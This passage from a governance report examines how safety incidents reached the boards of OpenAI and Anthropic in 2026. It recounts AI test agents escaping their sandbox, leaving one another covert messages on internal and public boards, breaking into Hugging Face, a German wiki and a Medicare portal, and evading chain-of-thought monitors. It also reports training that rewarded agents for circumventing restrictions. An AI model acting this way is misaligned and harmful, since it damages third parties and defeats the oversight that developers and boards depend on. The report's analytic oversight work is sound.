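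All five members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, so most of what they read will probably come from the company itself. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, so the remark is only limited evidence about its oversight role.

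### What management must report under OpenAI's safety frameworks

OpenAI's main safety policy is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 2025. It covers AI abilities that could cause "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Decisions about a new model go through four stages:

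1. Staff test the model and compile the results in a report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the report and recommends what to do.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the decision.
4. The SSC oversees that decision.

Management has a good deal of control over what reaches the fourth stage. It appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms, and it can decide without waiting for the SAG.

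According to an appendix, the committee "will be given visibility into processes", and it can review decisions and require management to provide reports and information. The Foundation's board can then reverse a decision. The right to require reports has no exception for sensitive or embarrassing material, but it works only when the committee knows what to ask for. It would not have helped the directors in 2022, who did not know to ask about the India test.

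None of the framework's procedures for handling bad news includes a step for telling the SSC. When a risk of severe harm develops quickly, the SAG can consider it on a "fast track" while its chair coordinates an immediate response with management. Employees who suspect a violation of the framework can report it under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers safety concerns, allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. OpenAI undertakes to investigate these reports and correct any problems it finds. Such a violation would often be a process failure, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to telling the SSC about it.

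In September 2024, OpenAI also promised a single framework for model launches, which the SSC would approve. But under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG recommends changes to that document, management decides on them, and the SSC oversees management. On paper, then, the SSC no longer approves the rules itself. OpenAI may have been referring to a different document in its promise, or the SSC may have approved the text privately.

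OpenAI had not replaced the framework by September 2026, although the text was badly out of date. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level of capability. It was still rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the existing framework, which predates the restructuring, only the board can reverse a decision. Under the later terms with the states, the SSC can itself order safeguards or stop a release, and those terms presumably prevail.

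OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to make this a rule. If the SSC received these documents, it could examine them well before a release, at the stage where agents had been escaping from their test environments.

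The second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, came out in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document covers incidents in more detail. When someone detects a possible incident, staff follow OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether it qualifies, grade its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". OpenAI also commits to making any legally required report to the authorities by the deadline. The section on incidents does not mention the SSC or any other board body.

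The section on changes to the framework requires management to present material updates to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU. There is no matching duty to tell the SSC when somebody breaks the framework. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has not followed the EU's code of practice, it must draw up a plan to correct this, but it has no stated duty to show the plan to either body.

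For EU purposes, OpenAI Ireland's directors oversee "systemic risk", which includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Yet the framework guarantees them only the same notice of material updates. Much of what they would need to know happens at the American parent, whose staff would have to pass it on. The framework does not set out how the Irish directors and the SSC should share what they learn, and after a serious failure each could reasonably assume that management had told the other.

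In September 2026, OpenAI did adopt some firm deadlines for informing the public. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a case. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other companies, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose a case can take it to senior leadership.

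Public disclosure could give the SSC a backstop, though a slow one, since its members can read OpenAI's website. The oldest of the first six cases dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. Legal or security obligations can also delay the details, with no fixed limit on the delay in the hardest cases. A director who relies on public notices will learn of a serious breach at the same time as reporters and competitors.

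### No public deadline for telling the SSC about a failure

The table sets out the reporting duties in OpenAI's published commitments, including duties to people other than the SSC for comparison.

| Document | Triggering event | What OpenAI must report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 update | A major model release | Safety evaluations | SSC | No date given, but before release if the power to delay is to mean anything |
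| September 2024 update | None (routine) | Technical assessments and post-release monitoring | SSC and full board | "Regular" |
| Preparedness Framework | A demand from the SSC | Reports and information needed for oversight | SSC | No deadline |
| California memorandum and Delaware terms | The company's board receives information | The same regular information, plus anything further on safety and security | SSC chair | No deadline |
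| California memorandum | A material change to the SSC's authority | Notice of the change | California attorney general | In advance |
| California memorandum | A change of control, mission, voting rights or headquarters | Written notice with all material facts | California attorney general | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| Frontier Governance Framework | A material update to the framework | The update | SSC and OpenAI Ireland's board | No deadline for the boards; publication within 30 days |
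| Frontier Governance Framework | An AI safety incident | Notice of the incident | "Appropriate internal teams" | No published deadline |
| Frontier Governance Framework | An incident that the law makes reportable | Relevant findings | Public authorities | The legal deadline |
| Misalignment reporting framework | A case of model misbehaviour that OpenAI decides to disclose | A public report | The public | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases |

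None of these commitments requires management to tell the SSC about an incident, a near miss or a process failure within a set time. The closest is the promise of regular reports on monitoring after release, which should include serious incidents involving released models. Those reports would not cover most failures during training and testing, and an executive could leave out a near miss without breaking the promise.

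OpenAI may well have stricter rules that it has not published. The Foundation's board set out the SSC's authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release. The contract behind the approval right and the agreement on staff and resources are also private, although California was due to receive a copy of the contract. The incident response plan could list Kolter as someone to call within the hour. Any of these documents might contain the duty that is missing from the public ones.

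The committee could also have created the duty itself. Since it can require reports from management, it could issue a standing order that management report every incident above a certain severity within 24 hours and every skipped review within a week. It would not need a new charter or anybody's permission. The SSC may have done this, or its members may get prompt calls about serious failures without any rule. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Not For Private Gain could not establish, however, whether the members had heard about the earlier escapes from test environments, and it has asked OpenAI to disclose how the company kept them informed.

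### Who prepares the committee's information

The SSC depends on specialists inside OpenAI to work out what a model can do and how dangerous that is. The Preparedness team did this for several years. The 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework made the team responsible for evaluating and forecasting risks and for reporting regularly to the SAG.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), summarising the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that OpenAI had moved responsibility for each kind of risk to senior staff in existing teams, apparently without job losses, and had described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. Constantin objected that no single team now had a view of all the risks.

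An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two sides largely agree that separate leads now handle separate risks, but they disagree over whether a team still exists, which an outsider cannot settle without an organisation chart.

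The new arrangement gives the SSC an obvious person to question, since Jain is responsible for all three subjects. But the Hugging Face breach involved both hacking skill and a failure to control agents, and problems that span subjects are easier to miss when specialists work separately and only their manager sees everything. If Jain is too busy to connect two leads' findings, or plays one down, the SAG may never consider the connection, and the SSC will have no reason to ask about it.

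The reorganisation does not seem to have broken any published promise to the committee. The 2025 framework requires someone to compile the test results for the SAG, but OpenAI did not specify which team. OpenAI's September 2024 update promised the committee briefings from "company leadership" and regular contact with the safety and security teams, and the company can still provide both. Kolter and Christiano know enough about machine learning to question the research leads directly, without waiting for a summary from Jain or an executive.

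## How warnings travelled inside OpenAI before and after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had seen warning signs eight weeks before OpenAI announced the breach. The company later published a technical report with many events timed to the minute, so outsiders can trace those signs through the five steps from an event to a board and work out how long each took.

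### The chronology of the Hugging Face breach

The incidents began in training runs in May and continued in ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they used an internal server that supplied them with software to post messages to each other, and then found ways to reach the internet through it. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The day count starts around 26 May, when OpenAI says staff first saw the activity.

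| Date (2026) | Event | Who at OpenAI knew | Days since first sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start leaving messages for one another | Apparently nobody | – |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | That team | 0 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a test whose agents are using the message board, and on-call staff let the test run on | The responders | 32 |
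| 5 July | After the overloaded server fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it and open a security incident | Leaders of the response, who do not know about the message board | 40 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | The same leaders | 42 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | 46–48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | Anyone who read the announcement, but not that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 51 |
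| 19 July | Another alert leads responders to start stopping the tests | The responders | 54 |
| 20 July | Responders link the agents to the break-in and tell Hugging Face | Responders and, by about this point, executives | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the breach | Everyone | 56 |

### Where the warnings stopped

Staff first noticed the message board about two weeks after the agents started it. In July, when much more was at stake, they took nearly as long to notice a problem. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and the alert that exposed them came eleven days later. During that time, they spent about three days inside Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's "chain of thought",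 the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not run the software on these tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after the breach using what it had learned about these agents, and it is easier to detect an attack one has already studied than a new one.

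The classification step went wrong on 27 June. Responders correctly worked out that agents were using a message board and moving around the network, but on-call staff then advised that the test could continue. The mistake is understandable because agents in a hacking test will set off hacking alerts. However, these agents had left the boundaries of the test, which made this at least a near miss. OpenAI later found that on 26 May, agents in unrelated work had used other people's login details to post material on Hugging Face. That was an incident by the plainer definitions. OpenAI has not said whether the team that saw forbidden internet access in May also saw this activity.

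The most damaging failure was in escalation. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders who handled the server failure still did not know about it. They treated the failure as a break-in on one server, so they closed the flaws they had found, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. The rebuild accidentally wiped the message board, and within about a day of the restart the agents had made a new one. If the leaders had known that agents had been cooperating for nearly eight weeks, they would have had reason to ask why, as well as how the agents got in.

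OpenAI has not explained whom the May team told, if anyone. In its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report on 26 August, the company wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it wrote "could have". The blog post's wording comes closer to admitting a mistake, and the chronology supports it.

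OpenAI moved quickly after the alert on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests within six hours and made the link to Hugging Face the next day, and the company told the public the day after that. Getting from the first sighting to a formal security incident had taken 40 days because the information was slow to reach somebody who thought it was serious.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about who deserves credit for the discovery. Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI recognised its own role only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both accounts are partly right. OpenAI's own tool raised the alert, but the alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and responders linked that activity to the attack by comparing their findings with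 Hugging Face's.

### When the directors first heard

The earliest public sign that any director knew about the breach came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that it was "regularly briefing our Safety and Security Committee" on new restrictions on its research systems and their effects. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July OpenAI added that it would take the finished review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

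None of these statements gives the date directors first heard. In the technical report's account of the initial response, OpenAI wrote that teams reported regularly to "executive leadership", but OpenAI did not mention directors there. The SSC appears only in the closing paragraph on incident response, where OpenAI describes the committee's role and says the investigation went through its usual safety governance. The August blog post does not name any board body.

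No independent investigator has checked which people at OpenAI knew what, because the terms of the outside investigation excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the events in May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does provide strong evidence about the agents' behaviour. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack.

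The directors may have heard as early as 5 July, when responders opened the security incident. They would then have had two days to ask whether the tests should resume, and the SSC had the power to require safeguards first. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, so a director they briefed that day would not have learned of it. If the first briefing came on 20 July, the directors heard 55 days after the first sighting and 13 days after the tests resumed. By then the SSC could oversee the investigation but could not prevent the breach.

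Legal proceedings may eventually establish when the SSC heard. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Board minutes and briefing papers would show the date, and whether management told the SSC about the sightings in May and June or only about the breach.

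### The employees who warned executives

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the agents escaped, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed (Times report carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026).

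The Times saw the messages, so the evidence for the warning and the reply is good. The claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on the employees' accounts. The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, because the executives did answer. They apparently understood the concern but put the schedule first. Escalation had therefore worked, at least as far as management. It is unclear whether any executive passed the emails on to a director, which would have been up to the same executives who had just overruled the warning. The public heard on 29 September, eleven weeks after the breach.

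Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made most of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. If so, Altman would have had to ask others before he could inform directors who relied on him for news about security. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, but recognised that it had to improve faster.

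Those channels do not guarantee that a director will see a concern. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, found that OpenAI promises in its policy on raising concerns to acknowledge a concern within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The policy describes the SSC as only "potentially" part of the review.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that, even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, employees took security concerns to top leaders and the directors. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Because the employees mainly worried about outsiders, including foreign governments, stealing the company's information, and most of the directors have changed since then, this is weak evidence that the current directors knew about poor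 monitoring of agents. It does suggest that a board had reason to ask its own questions about security at OpenAI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, went further in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), writing that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. This is premature as a judgement of what the directors did before the breach, because nobody has shown that they knew of the emails. It has more force from 29 September on, when any director could read about the warning in a newspaper.

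### The German wiki

From May to June 2026, OpenAI agents left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). They used it as a message board to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. The edits did much less damage than the Hugging Face breach, but they were evidence about its cause. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, points out that these agents were doing ordinary web searches. This suggested that agents would cooperate without permission even on harmless tasks. Directors who heard only about Hugging Face might reasonably have concluded that the problem was limited to tests of hacking.

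*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reported that two outside researchers came across the edits by searching the open web, without OpenAI's help. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

*OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the accusation, as Nolan reports it, was about executives. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) also reported that OpenAI officials had kept the matter secret while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did not say in its statement when it found out.

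Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI knew even before the Hugging Face breach. Part of his evidence is that visitors from OpenAI internet addresses looked at the wiki just before the agents' activity stopped. This is suggestive, but an address alone doesn't show whether a visitor was an employee or one of the company's agents. If he is right, somebody at OpenAI had another chance to connect the warning signs before the tests resumed on 7 July.

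The wording of OpenAI's public updates could be accurate whether or not the company knew about the wiki. On 28 July it wrote that it had found no other activity of the same "severity or scale" as the Hugging Face breach. Its 26 August blog post described agents leaving notes for each other "in some external system", without naming a site. A director who relied on these posts would not have learned that agents had filled a public website with messages.

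The SSC was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face breach during these weeks, so it was the obvious body to tell about a second message board. Whether anyone did is not public. Nolan reports that two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived.

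Other organisations then began searching their own records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced on 5 October that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data. It searched its records because of the earlier disclosures, which is one practical reason to disclose incidents promptly.

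### The Australian Medicare portal

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026 and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks such cases, also dates the breach to June and lists it alongside the Hugging Face and Wikimedia cases.

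The delay was between two and four months, depending on the exact days. These dates do not show how much of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. This matters for judging management, because discovering the breach in September and reporting it that week would mean OpenAI had poor monitoring, while discovering it in June would mean it withheld information from a government whose system its agent had entered. It is also unclear whether executives told the SSC before they told Australia, or at all.

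The victim was a government agency, and the portal held health data. Most executives would recognise that such an incident should go to the board, whatever the size of the damage. If the directors heard late about this case too, unfamiliarity with AI misbehaviour would be a poor excuse for the delay.

### OpenAI's changes to its incident response

OpenAI accepted that weak escalation had contributed to the Hugging Face breach. In the technical report, it promised to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how severe each kind is, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. The rules on restarts are directly relevant to 7 July, when tests resumed under leaders who were missing much of the relevant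 information.

The company also added alerts to its chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On-call staff who let a test continue on 27 June because they saw no need to stop it would now need a good reason to let it run. The new rule is probably the most valuable of the changes, because it removes much of the temptation to give a doubtful event a low grade.

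These changes slowed OpenAI's model development. The company paused one kind of training for its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Axios reported that OpenAI tightened its practices partly because it had found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

Astra also exposes a weakness in the plan. The new alerts depend heavily on chain of thought, and Nolan reports that OpenAI's own tests found a substantial decline in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals about possible misbehaviour. OpenAI is adding other sensors on its networks and machines, which should help, but they are closer to the kind of tool that raised the alert staff misjudged in June.

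According to 杨's summary, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, blames both poor security and careless training that inclined the models towards such behaviour. OpenAI's findings partly support him. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, and it has promised to change that. Kokotajlo added that other AI companies are not much better.

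None of the published changes includes a step for telling the SSC. OpenAI has published response times in minutes for its engineers but no deadline for informing its directors. The full response plan, which is not public, may cover this.

### The misalignment disclosure framework

After the wiki story broke, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, testing or use. It promised a disclosure framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The framework, published later in September, has three tracks: six business days for cases ready to publish, twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and no firm deadline for complex ones, which usually involve other companies.

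The first two tracks would have made a large difference in May. If the team that saw the message board had flagged it on 26 May, and the deadline had run from that day, OpenAI would have published by 3 June on the fastest track or by 11 June on the second. Either date is about a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July could have read about the message board on OpenAI's website before doing so.

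The third track is the weakest because it has no firm deadline. All three cases could have ended up there, since Hugging Face, the German wiki and the Medicare portal all belonged to somebody else. OpenAI has a fair reason for the exception, because publishing the details of a breach before the victim has repaired its systems can invite further attacks. But that reason does not justify a delay in telling the victim or the SSC, who could both hear privately long before the public does.

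OpenAI had published 19 cases under the framework by 16 October, most of them dating from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The long delays partly reflect a backlog from before the framework existed, so cases that begin after September will be a fairer test of the new deadlines.

Employees can appeal to senior leadership against a decision not to publish. This helps when a cautious middle manager blocks publication, but it would have done little in the wiki case as the employees describe it, because they accused executives of wanting silence. The framework does not commit OpenAI to telling the SSC when a case is flagged, when publication is refused or when an employee appeals. If employees could appeal to the committee, people who do not run the company would consider the decision and learn which cases management preferred not to publish.

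Outside critics mostly want a legal duty to disclose instead. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". Mowshowitz likewise argues that disclosure of rogue AI activity must be mandatory, because OpenAI knew about the wiki and chose not to tell anyone. Their case for informing the public is strong. METR's investigators, however, worried that harsh treatment of a company that opens its records might discourage others from doing the same. That worry applies much less to informing a company's own directors, who can read a bad report in private.

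## Anthropic's trust and the boards of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI relies on a committee of directors to oversee safety. Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outsiders called trustees, the power to choose most of its directors. The trustees are one step further from the engineers than OpenAI's committee is, because a warning normally has to go from staff to management to the board before a director can take it to the trust.

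### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, which called for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove some directors. Anthropic phased in this power and promised that the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC.

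Stockholders ordinarily elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but that legal form does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic created the trust to supply that accountability. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance".

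The trust kept its power when Anthropic sold shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares were trading by 20 November 2026. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board's authorised members. The trust has no vote on most other questions. A single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

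*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

The right to choose a majority of directors does not guarantee that a majority is in place. In early October 2026, before the share sale, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked out who held each of the seven seats:

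| Who elected the director | Directors |
|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Preferred shareholders, who are investors | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat |

The empty seat had been Jay Kreps's until he left the board in May. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. Liddell's place in the table is inferred by elimination, because Anthropic did not announce who had appointed him. If that inference is right, the trust's appointees were not a majority when Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins in July.

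The trust was also short of members. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Another seat was already open, so his departure left three trustees until Stubbs joined in October. The three were Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. One seat was still empty in late October.

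Trustees give up any financial interest in Anthropic so that they can judge it freely. The prospect of a senior job there could weaken that independence, though Cuéllar's move does not suggest that he was a lenient trustee. A rule making former trustees wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce the problem.

Management also has a strong position on the board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it, and a board's chair usually has a large say in what the board discusses.

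### What the trustees have a right to know

The trust's clearest published right to information concerns large changes to the company. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the Class T stock includes "protective provisions" that require it to notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. loops gives two examples from the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. Anthropic must tell the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changes hands.

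These provisions would be valuable if management tried to sell the company's most powerful model to a buyer the trustees distrusted, but they are of little use for incidents. An agent that breaks into another company's computers does not transfer the model or shares, and the company cannot give advance notice of an accident. The rule might not cover even the theft of a model, because it was written for transfers that Anthropic makes itself.

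Accounts differ on how much the trust can do with the information it gets. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a trust that can block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic expressly denies in the prospectus that the trustees have authority over daily management or setting strategy. The two are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it has chosen. In loops's interpretation of the notice provisions, the trust hears of a planned action and can then try to stop it through those directors.

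Trustees also learn things by giving advice. According to Kahn, they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its effects on society. An executive who wants useful advice has to describe the problem, so trustees could learn more this way than from a formal notice. But through advising, they hear only about the questions executives choose to ask. An executive might well consult the trust about releasing a new model but might see no reason to ask about a monitor that has just failed.

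The chair of OpenAI's SSC has a stronger right to information on paper, since he must receive what the company's directors get. Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust contains no equivalent. Trustees can choose directors who will insist on good information and remove those who don't, but to use that power well they need some idea of what the directors knew and how they responded.

Either the trust agreement or a separate Voting Agreement might let trustees see board papers, question staff or receive incident reports. Neither was public in early October, as loops noted. loops thought Anthropic might publish them as part of the share sale, and argued that it should already have done so.

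### Noncompliance and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main safety policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. It links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards Anthropic applies, much as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. Under the original version, the board had to consult the trust before approving any change to the policy, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. This requirement meant that trustees would hear about a proposed change before it took effect, but it did not let them veto the change, and it did not cover violations of the existing policy.

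Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report suspected noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer investigated the reports and regularly updated the board on substantial cases and overall trends. The policy also required a way for staff to take reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors instead.

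This was a duty to tell the board about process failures, which is more than OpenAI's published framework offers the SSC. But the officer, a member of management, still had a good deal of discretion, because the officer decided which cases were substantial and "regularly" set no deadline. The officer was also close to the chief executive. Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish in the post in October 2024, and both are among the seven co-founders. An employee might have hesitated to report a decision by the founders to a co-founder, even a conscientious one.

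Test results were shared more widely than reports of noncompliance. When Anthropic concluded that a new model did not need stronger safeguards, the chief executive and the officer made the final decision on whether to go ahead. If they approved, they then had to share the decision, the underlying report and any internal or outside comments with the board and the trust before proceeding. They could also approve interim safeguards when the required ones were not ready, provided that the interim safeguards gave the same level of assurance.

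The difference matters most when someone skips a test. A trustee would have received the report on a finished evaluation, but noncompliance had to be reported to the board. Unless a director or an executive told them, the trustees could have had a complete set of test results without knowing that one of the tests had been late or badly run.

When Anthropic published the 2024 version, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had not fully met some other requirements. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. A three-day delay is hardly a "substantial" case, but a board that saw several such delays in a year would have reason to ask whether the testing team had enough people. The requirement to report overall trends was therefore sensible.

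Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. This could affect what a board hears even if the reporting procedure stays the same. Under the old promise, continuing to train a model without the required safeguards would have been noncompliance, and the officer would have had to consider reporting it. Without the promise, the same conduct may break no rule, in which case a duty to report noncompliance would not cover it. The revision also replaced the entire 2024 text, so the 2024 procedure is better evidence of how Anthropic handled noncompliance then than of its rules now.

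Under the revised policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Because the reports are public, trustees can read them whether or not an executive sends them a copy. But an incident that happens just after one report might not appear in another for six months.

### The break-ins of 2026

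Anthropic's incidents show that a reporting duty can do little when nobody notices the event. After OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed were involved, and four of those six affected the same organisation. The earliest incident dated from April.

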